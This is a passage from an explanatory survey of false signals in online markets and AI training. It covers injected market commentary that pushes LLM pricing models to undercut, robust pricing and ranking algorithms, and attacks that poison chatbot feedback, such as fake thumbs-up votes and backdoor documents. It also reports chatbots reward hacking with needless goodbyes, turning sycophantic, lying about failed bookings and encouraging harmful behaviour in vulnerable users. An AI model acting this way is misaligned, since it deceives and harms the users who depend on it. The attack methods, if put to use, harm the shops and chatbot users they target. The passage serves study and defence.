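Sellers can also exploit these preferences. In another experiment, an AI seller saw competitors' sales data and made small changes to a product's description, but not to the product itself. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of the tests, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model.

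Agents place one order in 6,150, too few to change most sales figures this way. The bias could still enter through the much larger number of people who ask a chatbot what to buy and then place the order themselves. Those sales would look human, so removing agents' orders from the data would not remove the bias. The size of this effect depends on how often people accept the chatbot's first suggestion, which the mock-shop experiments did not test.

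### When an agent's purchase is real demand

A purchase by an AI agent is arguably still real demand, because a customer paid for the product and will use it. This argument is strongest when the customer told the agent exactly what to buy. If someone asks for a particular brand of coffee, the order expresses their preference as well as their own click would.

Guo and colleagues analyse an ideal version of this case. In their theoretical model, the agent knows how much each customer will pay for quality and selects the best of three products, and the customer approves the purchase. They compare this agent with an assistant that recommends the two best products and lets the customer choose. Customers give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, so with the assistant, some switch from a high-quality product to a cheaper one and end up worse off, even though the high-quality product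 has also become cheaper. In this model, the agent's purchase is better evidence of what the customer wants than the customer's own choice.

Real agents have less information than that. The prompt in the mock shop specified only the kind of product, so the model had to supply the other requirements itself. The order was good evidence that someone wanted a stapler, but weak evidence that they preferred the one the model chose. A customer's approval adds little to that evidence unless they would have rejected a poor choice among the eight options.

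A shop predicting next week's orders should include AI agents' preferences, because the agents will probably buy the same products again. But if it also uses sales to rank products for human shoppers, it should not count each agent's choice as another person's opinion. Returns could help show where agents' choices differ from customers' preferences, since customers can send back products that an agent chose and they did not like.

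### One sentence about weak demand

Sellers can also use a language model to set prices. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested what happens when a competitor alters the information such a model reads. In their title, "market signal" means any market information the model receives, such as a price or a line of commentary, rather than a recorded customer action.

In the simulation, two firms with equally good products each let a language model choose a price for 300 rounds. Each product cost $1 to make. The models saw recent prices and their own firm's profits, along with the figures that determine demand. The share of shoppers who bought from firm 1 was

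exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [1 + exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and exp is the exponential function. A firm that undercut its competitor therefore gained many of its customers, but not all of them.

Lee and Park then added a sentence to one firm's information: "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand." Every number stayed the same, and demand did not weaken. They repeated each test with five random seeds and measured profits over the last 50 rounds with the index

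(average profit − competitive profit) / (highest joint profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 when the firms earn what they would in ordinary competition, where each charges its best price given the other's, and 1 when they earn the most they could by acting together. The formula above gives a competitive price of about $1.47 and a joint price of about $1.92. If both firms sell at cost, they earn nothing and the index is about −1.95, so a lower index means they are losing money.

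The sentence had its largest effect on Gemma-9B, whose index fell from −0.15 to −3.84. If both firms charged the same price, an index of −3.84 would mean a price of about 57 cents for a product that costs them $1, close to the simulation's minimum of 50 cents. The index fell by 2.76 for Llama-8B and 2.70 for Mistral-7B. It moved by only 0.35 for Qwen-72B, which could have been chance (p = 0.08). A group of three market comments changed Gemma-27B's index by only 0.06 on average, but the model was already selling almost at cost without them.

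Larger models were not reliably safer. The index moved by 1.88 for Llama-70B and by 0.72, 1.39, 0.45 and 0.35 for the four Qwen models, from smallest to largest. It fell by 2.54 for GPT-4o-mini, 2.49 for GPT-4o and 1.13 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the three commercial models.

The content of the weak-demand sentence seems to matter more than the mere addition of text. Lee and Park tested three neutral sentences on three models and found no statistically significant change in any of the nine combinations, while the weak-demand sentence produced a significant change in all three models. But the models' prices were unstable even without an attack. With no added sentence, Llama-8B scored −1.19 in the main tests and +0.79 in the control tests, a difference larger than the weak-demand sentence's effect on several other models.

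The attack would also reduce the attacker's own profit, because the competitor's price moved 83% to 99% as much as the target's in the two-firm markets. Shoppers would pay less. Changes to the way prices appeared, such as "147 cents" instead of "1.47", were potentially more useful to an attacker, raising Llama-8B's index by an average of 1.28.

An attacker would need access to the information that the pricing model uses, perhaps by controlling a service that supplies competitors' prices or market news. Lee and Park found the weakness in a simulation and do not claim that anyone exploits it in real markets. But a similar mistake could happen without an attacker. In the hotel example, agents cut bookings per search by half. If an automated summary wrongly described this as weakening demand, a pricing model might lower its prices in response.

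### Deleting the sentence or limiting the price

Lee and Park tested two defences. The first cleans the input before the model reads it by deleting the line of market commentary, removing dollar signs and some notes, and converting cents to dollars. The second leaves the commentary in but tells the model to charge at least the product's cost, stay between $1.00 and $2.50, and change its price by no more than 15% per round. If the model's price breaks a limit, the software adjusts it to fit. The table gives the profit index for the seven models with reported results for both defences.

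| Model | No attack | Weak-demand sentence | Sentence deleted | Price limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | +0.36 | −1.89 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −0.21 | −1.70 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | −1.45 | −1.74 |
| Qwen-7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | −1.41 | −1.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.59 | −1.95 | +0.61 | −1.52 |
| GPT-4o | +0.61 | −1.88 | +0.08 | −1.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.72 | −0.41 | +0.59 | −1.09 |

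Deleting the sentence worked much better. The results did not return exactly to their original level, partly because the cleaning also changes how prices appear. The price limits stopped the worst losses, but most models then sold only slightly above cost. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned less with the limits than without them.

Deleting all market commentary also removes commentary that is true. In the simulation, demand never changed and the model already had the relevant figures, so removing the sentence lost no useful information. A real shop might need to know about a port strike or a competitor's product recall before either affects its sales. Its software would have to filter comments by the reliability of their sources instead of removing them all.

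Another possibility is to look for signs of manipulation inside the model. Lee and Park trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four open models, and the simplest kind distinguished altered inputs from normal ones perfectly in all 11 comparisons they could check. But the classifiers had learned to recognise particular changes to the inputs, rather than whether a claim about demand was true. A shop that rents a commercial model also usually can't see the model's internal activity.

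## Ranking and pricing algorithms built to withstand false signals

The defences described so far try to find and remove false signals. Another approach is to assume that some will get through and design learning algorithms that lose as little as possible when they do. The question is then how much of the harm from C false signals even the best possible algorithm cannot avoid.

Pricing is the simplest case. A seller offers the same product to one buyer per round for T rounds. Every buyer is willing to pay up to the same amount, v, but the seller does not know v and sees only whether each price leads to a sale. A seller who knew v would charge it every time and earn T × v. The regret is the shortfall from that amount:

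R = T × v − (p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … + p_T y_T),

where p_t is the price in round t, and y_t is 1 if p_t is no higher than v and 0 if it is higher. An adversary can replace the true result y_t with a false report s_t, but only within the corruption budget:

(number of rounds in which s_t differs from y_t) ≤ C.

### A search that one fake sale ruins

Suppose prices run from 0 to 1 and the most a buyer will pay, v, is 0.60. The seller searches by halving the range and starts at 0.50. A real sale at that price shows that v is between 0.50 and 1, so the seller tries 0.75. A competitor arranges a fake sale, and the seller wrongly concludes that v is between 0.75 and 1. It tries 0.875, then 0.8125, and ends up charging about 0.75. It never makes another real sale and loses 0.60 in revenue each round, or about 600,000 over a million rounds.

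A false refusal also does lasting damage. If a visitor who would have paid 0.50 pretends not to want the product, the search moves below 0.50 and stays there. The seller then makes a sale every round but earns about 0.10 less each time than it could have. This attack is cheaper, since the visitor only has to leave without buying, and it is harder to notice because sales look excellent.

### Testing both ends of the interval

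*Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) keeps the halving search but tests both ends of the current interval before each new step. If the interval is right, the lower end should produce a sale and the upper end should not. If either test fails, the algorithm goes back to the previous, wider interval. The table follows the example with one fake sale and leaves out tests at 0 and 1, which the algorithm always counts as passed.

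| Price | Reason for trying it | Reported result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Middle of 0 to 1 | Sale | Search 0.50 to 1 |
| 0.50 | Lower end of 0.50 to 1 | Sale | Continue |
| 0.75 | Middle of 0.50 to 1 | Sale (false) | Search 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.75 | Lower end of 0.75 to 1 | No sale | Return to 0.50 to 1 |
| 0.50 | Lower end of 0.50 to 1 | Sale | Continue |
| 0.75 | Middle of 0.50 to 1 | No sale | Search 0.50 to 0.75 |

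The fake sale adds three rounds to the search and costs the seller 1.30 in total, instead of 0.60 in every later round. The upper-end test would detect the false refusal in the same way, because a price of 0.50 would unexpectedly produce a sale.

The competitor could fake the next test too. But each false report moves the search at most one step farther from the right interval, and each step with only true reports moves it one step closer, so the number of wasted steps grows in proportion to C.

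After about log₂ T halvings (20 for a million rounds), the interval is no wider than 1/T. If the interval is right, the seller can charge its lower end from then on and lose at most 1 in total. Before settling on that price, a seller who knows C tests both ends until the interval has passed C + 1 times. A wrong interval fails every honest test, so it could pass that often only with C + 1 false reports.

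A seller who does not know C can never be completely sure that the interval is right. The main danger is an interval that is too low, because prices at its lower end keep producing sales. Testing the upper end would reveal the mistake, but if the interval is right, each test loses a sale. The algorithm therefore tests the upper end at random, and less often the longer the interval has lasted. The adversary may know the probability of a test, but has to decide whether to interfere before the seller draws the price.

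### How the loss grows with C

When the seller knows C, the regret is at most a constant multiple of C + log T, written O(C + log T). When the seller does not know C, it is O(C + log² T) with high probability.

The best earlier result, in *Robust Contextual Pricing* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2025), was a method with a regret of O(C log log T) in this setting if the seller knows C. According to Kalupahana and colleagues, the best earlier bound for unknown C was O((C + log T) log log T). The table shows the four formulas for a million rounds, without their constants.

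| False reports | Earlier, C known | 2026, C known | Earlier, C unknown | 2026, C unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 21 | 90 | 398 |
| 10 | 43 | 30 | 129 | 407 |
| 100 | 432 | 120 | 518 | 497 |
| 1,000 | 4,317 | 1,020 | 4,403 | 1,397 |

The table shows that the new bounds are better when there are many false reports, because each additional false report adds a fixed amount to the bound instead of an amount that depends on T. The table cannot show exactly when one method overtakes another, because the constants differ.

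The constants matter in practice. For known C, Kalupahana and colleagues prove that the regret is at most 5 log T + 19C + 3. With a million rounds and ten false reports, that is about 290, compared with 600,000 for the ruined search. The bound for unknown C is much looser. If the seller accepts a 1% chance that it fails, it is about 11,600 for the same rounds and false reports. With only 10,000 rounds it is about 8,200, which is more than the 6,000 the seller would lose by never selling anything. The guarantee is therefore no use to a small shop, though the algorithm might still work well there.

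Castiglioni and Stradi (2026) show in *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* that the log² T term is necessary. Their proof compares a market where v is 0.5 and nobody cheats with one where v is 1 and an adversary makes it look like 0.5. In the first market, every price above 0.5 loses a sale, so a low-regret algorithm can rarely test one. But if it runs too few of these tests, an adversary who attacks rounds at random in the second market has a small but real chance of corrupting all of them. The seller would then keep charging half of what buyers would pay. The log² T term is the regret from running enough tests to make this sufficiently unlikely.

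The same paper extends the method to prices that depend on features of the product or buyer, such as size or location. When the seller knows C, it divides its evidence into at least 2C + 1 separate sets, so that sound sets outnumber spoiled ones. Suppose C is 1 and three sets give safe prices of 0.598, 0.599 and, because of a false report, 0.90. The seller takes the second highest, 0.599. If the false report had produced 0.10 instead, the second highest would be 0.598. Either way, the price is just below the true 0.60. The drawback is that computing time grows roughly as the number of rounds, T, raised to the power of the number of features. With three features and a million rounds, that is 10^18.

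### Why some loss is unavoidable

No deterministic algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C, even if it knows C. The argument compares two markets, one where buyers will pay 1/3 and one where they will pay 2/3. In the second market, the adversary spends the first C rounds reporting what buyers in the first market would have done. The seller sees the same reports in both markets during those rounds, so it charges the same prices.

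Any price up to 1/3 loses at least 1/3 in the second market, and any higher price loses the first market's sale, worth 1/3. The losses in the two markets therefore total at least C/3 over those rounds, so the seller must lose at least C/6 in one of them. Random prices do not help on average, because the same bound on the total holds for every sequence of prices the seller might draw.

Gupta and colleagues also rule out a regret of O(C + log log T). The best possible regret without false reports is of order log log T, so no algorithm can match that and also limit the extra regret to a fixed amount per false report.

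### How fakes mislead optimistic rankings

Many ranking algorithms are designed to favour promising products that they have rarely shown. The best-known family, upper confidence bound (UCB) methods, gives each product a score equal to its observed click rate plus a bonus that shrinks as the product gets more views. A product that starts with a few lucky clicks rises, gets more views and falls back once its observed click rate drops to its true level.

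The correction works in only one direction, because customers don't see a product whose score is too low. Golrezaei and colleagues construct an attack on UCB for the case where customers look only at the top product. All real customers who see product 1 click it, and half of those who see product 2 click it. A first group of fake users clicks nothing, which lowers both products' scores. A second group clicks only product 2.

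Over a million visits, the attack requires about 760 fake users, using natural logarithms. After the first group, each product has had about 190 views and no clicks. With a standard bonus, product 1's score can never rise above 0.38 unless the shop shows it again. Product 2's click rate stays near or above 0.5, so the shop never shows product 1 again. The shop loses half a click per customer, or about 500,000 clicks in total.

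### Ranking with an allowance for fake users

Golrezaei and colleagues propose an algorithm called Fake-Aware Ranking for a shop that knows the number of fake users, C. If a product has had n views, C fake users can have moved its click rate by at most C/n. The algorithm adds C/n to the usual margin for chance around each product's click rate, and treats one product as better than another only when the resulting ranges no longer overlap.

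The products in the eleven-click example have click rates of 5% and 4%. If C is 100, and ignoring random variation, the shop cannot settle their order until each has had 20,000 views, which brings the allowance down to half a percentage point on each side. Until then, it gives the better place to whichever product has had less feedback, so misleading early feedback cannot keep a product hidden.

For a fixed set of products, the regret is O(C + log T). If the shop does not know C, a second algorithm, Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC), keeps several rankings at different levels of caution and chooses one at random for each visitor. Level 1 handles about half the visitors, level 2 a quarter, level 3 an eighth and so on. With 1,000 fake users, level 10 gets about one of them, so its conclusions are much more reliable than level 1's.

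But level 10 would learn very slowly from one visitor in 1,024. It therefore also uses the lower levels' records, at 1/1,024 of their normal weight, so that 1,000 fakes there count as about one. When a cautious level settles the order of two products, it passes the result down, and the algorithm discards any lower level's ranking that contradicts it. In an announcement by MIT Sloan (2020), Golrezaei said this communication lets the parallel copies learn the right level of caution. When C is unknown, the algorithm's regret is O((C + log T) log T).

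Golrezaei and colleagues tested both methods in a simulation with ten products, where customers looked at no more than four. About 20,000 of the two million visitors were fakes, who arrived early and promoted the sixth- and seventh-best products. A standard UCB method settled on a ranking that put both products in the top four, and it kept losing clicks. The two robust methods eventually found the right order. Surprisingly, FORC lost fewer clicks than the method that knew C, because FORC could discard the contaminated levels, while the other method needed a lot of honest data to outweigh the fakes.

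The simulation used smaller allowances than the proofs. This made both methods faster, but it also means the guarantees do not strictly apply to those runs.

### Majority votes among clicks

*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) presents M²UCB-V, an algorithm that reduces the influence of false clicks on its estimates. It randomly divides a product's records into small groups, takes the majority result in each group, and averages those results. A few false records have little effect as long as genuine records are the majority in every group.

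The algorithm has to convert the average of these majorities back into a click rate. If 30% of viewers click, at least two in a group of three will click 21.6% of the time, so the algorithm turns 21.6% back into 30%. It also runs versions that assume different values of C and drops those that perform worse. With K products, the stated regret is O(KC + K log T/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in click rate between a product that belongs in the list and one that does not.

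The experiments used 529 restaurants from a Yelp search for pizza in Philadelphia, 500 MovieLens films and 500 LastFM artists. Ghaffari and colleagues converted user ratings into click probabilities and simulated 40,000 lists of ten items. They reversed all the observed click results in up to 25% of the rounds, starting with the first round.

M²UCB-V had the lowest regret on Yelp and MovieLens at every corruption rate from 5% to 25%. On LastFM, it had the lowest regret up to 15%, but CascadeRAC, another robust method, did slightly better at 20% and above. In a representative set of tests, M²UCB-V's regret was 97% lower than that of a non-robust UCB method and 92% lower than CascadeRAC's. The researchers did not test FORC, the method of Golrezaei and colleagues, because they considered it similar to CascadeRAC and slightly weaker in theory.

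These results support the algorithm more than its guarantee, because the bound is uninformative at this scale. At a 5% rate, C is 2,000, and multiplying that by 500 products gives a million, which is 25 times the number of lists in the test.

Majority votes are also poorly suited to products that few viewers click. At a click rate of 4%, about average for the hotels in Expedia's data, most viewers in a group of five click in only about one group in 1,700. The algorithm would need thousands of views to tell such a product from one that nobody clicks, and larger groups would require even more. The stated regret doesn't show this factor because the proof includes it in the constants.

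### Buyers who differ and buyers who wait

The pricing guarantees assume that every buyer values the product equally, or that buyers with the same features do. Honest customers can easily break this assumption. In the shop where 30 of 100 visitors bought at $10 and 27 of 100 bought at $12, no single valuation fits the records. The best fit, a valuation below $10, makes all 57 sales look false. An algorithm that tests the ends of its interval would keep finding contradictions and backtracking, even though nobody had cheated.

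*Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers* (Lykouris, Nietert and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single valuation with a limited number of buyer types, and the seller knows neither the types nor their frequencies. This is much closer to a real shop, but it makes false reports harder to recognise, because a sale at a surprisingly high price could be fake or could come from a rare type of buyer.

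Real customers may also send misleading signals on purpose. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2025) gives the example of a bakery that buys milk every day and bids too little for several days to get the dairy to lower its price. An algorithm can't rely on a corruption budget (an assumed limit on the total corruption in its data) here, because every bid could be strategic.

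The mechanism learns only from secretly selected rounds, which limits the influence of any one bid, and it sometimes charges a random price. Suppose the milk is worth 0.60 to the bakery and it bids 0.30. If the random price is 0.45, the bakery misses a purchase that would have gained it 0.15. False bids therefore have an immediate cost and an uncertain benefit. This works only if buyers care more about savings now than later. Earlier research found that no algorithm can guarantee that the seller's average loss will shrink to zero against a buyer who values both equally.

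### When fakes are a constant share of traffic

Modelling an attack as a fixed budget of C false signals works if the attack ends. The seller's regret per round then shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, because a limited loss is spread over more rounds. But if fakes always make up 1% of traffic, C is 0.01 × T, and the regret per round does not shrink to zero.

In the pricing example, the proof for known C limits the loss to 19 per false report. At a 1% rate of false reports, that is up to 0.19 a round, almost a third of the 0.60 the seller could earn. Above about 3%, the bound exceeds 0.60 and no longer guarantees anything. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the two-market argument shows that some sellers must lose at least C/6, or about 0.0017 a round at a 1% rate.

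The ranking guarantee fails at an even lower share of fake users. With ten products, the proof for Fake-Aware Ranking allows up to 361 lost clicks per fake user, so it guarantees nothing once fakes exceed about 0.3% of visitors. The method still found the right order in the simulation with 1% fakes, which shows how pessimistic these worst-case proofs are. However, all those fakes came early. The researchers also set the number of fakes in proportion to the square root of the number of visitors, so in a test with 200 million visitors the share would have fallen to 0.1%.

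Over a full year, detected manipulation made up nearly 9% of the App Store reviews that Gu and colleagues collected. At such rates, a robust algorithm needs its data filtered first. If the filter removes 90% of fakes, a 1% share of fakes becomes 0.1%, and the pricing bound falls from 0.19 to about 0.02 per round.

Robust algorithms can still help against persistent manipulators by making each fake less valuable. With the UCB method, a manipulator can use about 760 fake users to hold the top place for the rest of the million visits. With a method whose loss is proportional to C, the manipulator has to keep paying for new fakes to stay there. This should be a stronger deterrent to a seller who pays a dollar for each fake order than to one who gets clicks almost for free.

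### Real shoppers who follow the fakes

The ranking models include one feedback loop, since customers see fewer of the products further down the page. But they assume each product has a fixed chance of being clicked when a real customer sees it. If a shop displays popularity counts like those Hanson and Putler inflated, fake activity can change the click rates the algorithm is trying to learn.

The corruption budget does not include these real clicks. Suppose 100 fake orders raise a product's sales count, and the higher count leads 200 real customers to click who otherwise would not have. The algorithm is built to tolerate 100 misleading signals but receives 300. Collecting more data will not reveal the mistake as long as the count stays on the page and keeps attracting customers. The shop could hide popularity counts while a product is new, or subtract fake orders from the displayed count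 when it finds them.

Assuming that click rates are fixed also rules out ordinary changes in what shoppers want. An umbrella that few people click in a dry month may deserve first place in a wet one, but an algorithm that permanently ranked it below another product during the dry month will keep it there.

### The cost of caution when nobody cheats

Guarding against false signals costs the seller revenue even if every signal is genuine. Suppose the seller in the pricing example prepares for 1,000 false reports and none come. Before settling on a price, it tests the upper end of the right interval 1,001 times and loses a sale worth 0.60 each time, about 600 in total. That is 10% of the possible revenue over 10,000 rounds, but 0.1% over a million.

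The random tests for unknown C cost less in this case. If the seller accepts a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, it makes about 720 tests at the upper end over a million rounds and loses about 430. The seller does not have to guess C, but it never stops testing completely.

The main drawback of robust ranking methods is that they take longer to learn. In the simulation by Golrezaei and colleagues, the ordinary UCB method did better than both robust methods at first, because it settled on a ranking quickly while they were still comparing products. In the tests by Ghaffari and colleagues, CascadeRAC was the worst method when there was no corruption, while M²UCB-V was among the best. FTRL, a non-robust method, also did very well on clean data, but it had the highest regret once the corruption rate rose above 5%.

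Much of the harm from allowing for fake users falls on new products. A shop that allows for 100 fake users needs tens of thousands of views before it can confirm a one-point advantage, and a good new product may go out of season before it gets them. The shop could allow for fewer fake users if it ranked products on something expensive to fake, such as completed purchases, instead of clicks.

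## User ratings as a training reward for chatbots

A shop ranks a fixed list of products and can count the clicks on each one, but a chatbot writes a new answer almost every time, and users rate very few of its answers. A developer who wants to train a chatbot on user ratings therefore has to estimate how users would have rated the rest.

### From votes to a reward signal

Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on past votes to predict whether users will approve of an answer. They then use reinforcement learning to shift the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

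If users voted by choosing between two answers, the reward model gives each answer a score, r, so that the predicted share of users who prefer A to B is

exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)].

If 60% of voters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. If 80% prefer it, the gap is 1.39. Some methods adjust the chatbot directly from the votes, without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this with choices between two answers, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does it with thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes on single answers.

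*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta used ratings from users of its Meta AI chatbot, who can put a heart on an answer. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the million conversations they used to train the reward model. The model's predictions correlated closely (0.95) with the heart rates of ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

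They then trained three versions of a chatbot using rewards for helpfulness and safety based on paid raters' judgments. The versions differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had as an additional reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
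| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase is small in absolute terms, about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The last column shows how the chatbot earned some of them. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight began to say goodbye for no reason, and did so repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

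The reward model also learned from the hearts to penalise justified refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a similar pattern in two public collections of chats, where the user messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, but this helped only marginally. They left hostile feedback in the data and relied on the safety reward to counteract it.

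Hearts are rare, as conversions are in advertising, so even a few false ones matter. If the 100,000 conversations with hearts came from about 100 million messages, fifty false hearts would be 0.00005% of the messages but 0.05% of the hearts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

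OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. In a second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and had also changed the chatbot's memory and how recent its data were. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

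For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and approval has a weight of 0.1, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.72. If the weights change to 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.71, even though the answers and the votes are the same.

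OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. But its trial with users measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so the trial was likely to favour a model trained to win those votes.

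By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and block releases over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

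This is good evidence that live feedback can change a deployed chatbot within one update. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the votes, because neither account compares the model with a version trained without them. OpenAI attributes the votes to its users and doesn't mention fake ones, so this isn't a case of synthetic activity.

Some of those users did want the more agreeable model, so their thumbs-up votes measured a real preference, though not one that OpenAI wanted to satisfy. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and said it would withdraw GPT-4o, users protested, and within days it agreed to keep GPT-4o for paying customers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would track GPT-4o's usage to decide when to retire it. The newsletter Tech Rundown quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that a model rewarded only for thumbs-up votes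 "just starts sucking up to you".

### Targeting the users who are easiest to sway

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulations that training on user approval could produce worse behaviour than flattery (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from users simulated by other language models.

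In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot told them about the error, so the trained chatbot stopped mentioning it and claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users discussed problems such as substance abuse, and some approved of answers that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

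The researchers used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped but sometimes made the manipulation subtler. In the booking test, the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and started talking users out of the trip. Mixing in safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

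These results are less realistic because the users were simulated. The 2% had descriptions that made them sound gullible, although the effect remained when the researchers left those hints out. Real people who want encouragement may also be harder to identify. The votes in this experiment were sincere, as they were in OpenAI's case. The chatbot changed what its users said and approved of, and then learned from the result. A search for fake accounts would not reveal this feedback loop.

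### One user's votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately false votes in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their imagined attacker is an ordinary user who cannot write the chatbot's answers or edit its training data. The user asks the chatbot to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when it picks the false one.

In the main tests, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. They repeated the tests with Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of the same size. The false votes concerned an imaginary animal, invented financial news, or code with a known security weakness.

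When the researchers asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, it chose the false one 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. For the financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Adding honest votes diluted the effect only slightly. With 100 false votes and 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

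A rate of 51% between two options is about what chance would produce, so the model no longer reliably treated the animal as imaginary, but it had not clearly come to treat it as real. The effects mostly disappeared when the researchers asked open questions, such as what the animal was. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false votes out of 10,000, only 16% of the open answers contained the false claim.

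Insecure code, by contrast, appeared in 60% of the model's answers to open programming tasks after just 200 false votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce a behaviour the model is already capable of than to teach it a new fact.

The training method also mattered. The model chose the false statement about the animal in 51% of cases with KTO, which most of the tests used, but in only about 11% with DPO. The researchers consider these results comparable, but the effect with DPO is much weaker. They did not attack a commercial chatbot, which would be larger and might filter its votes.

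### Fifty false votes

Honest votes did little to dilute the false ones in these tests because most of the honest votes were about other subjects. Suppose a chatbot collects a million honest votes, only 200 of them on a particular subject, and someone adds 50 false votes on that subject. The false votes make up 0.005% of all votes but 20% of the votes on that subject.

The table shows how this changes the gap between the scores of answers A and B when all the false votes favour B. A positive gap means the reward model scores A higher.

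| Subject | Real votes, A to B | With 50 false votes | False share | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, opinions divided | 120 to 80 | 120 to 130 | 20% | +0.41 | −0.08 |
| Rare, A clearly better | 160 to 40 | 160 to 90 | 20% | +1.39 | +0.58 |
| Popular, opinions divided | 12,000 to 8,000 | 12,000 to 8,050 | 0.25% | +0.41 | +0.40 |

In the first row, 41 false votes would have been enough to reverse the order, compared with 4,001 for the popular subject. In the second row, the reward model still scores A higher, but the reward for choosing it is less than half as large, so another reward could more easily outweigh it.

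The example treats each subject separately, but a real reward model applies what it learns from one subject to similar ones. Honest votes on related questions could correct some of the damage, or the false votes could distort the model's ratings on those questions too. A subject with 200 votes also affects few users, though they may be the people the attacker wants to reach.

The difference between rare and popular subjects may explain why researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether larger datasets are harder to corrupt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on data that included documents meant to teach them to write gibberish after a secret phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean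 data as the smallest. By contrast, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a proof that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

The secret phrase appears nowhere in the honest data, so it resembles a subject with no real votes. Someone who wants to change a chatbot's general behaviour has to outweigh every honest vote. Neither result comes from live user votes, but together they suggest that more voters protect popular subjects much better than obscure ones.

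Random errors do less damage than votes that all favour the same answer. If a fifth of the 200 real votes in the first row were reversed at random, A would still lead by 112 to 88. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed random votes in a public dataset and trained two reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of the votes halved the average score gap between good and bad answers in the smaller model, and reversing 33% did so in the larger one. But reversing 10% of the votes lowered the usual accuracy score by only 0.9 percentage points, so monitoring accuracy could miss the damage, as with recommender systems.

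The damage was greater when Wu reversed the votes on pairs whose answers were closest in quality. Reversing 30% of the votes this way nearly destroyed the reward signal. An attacker would have reason to choose such pairs, because changing the result takes the fewest false votes where honest opinion is almost evenly divided.

### Filtering without finding the false votes
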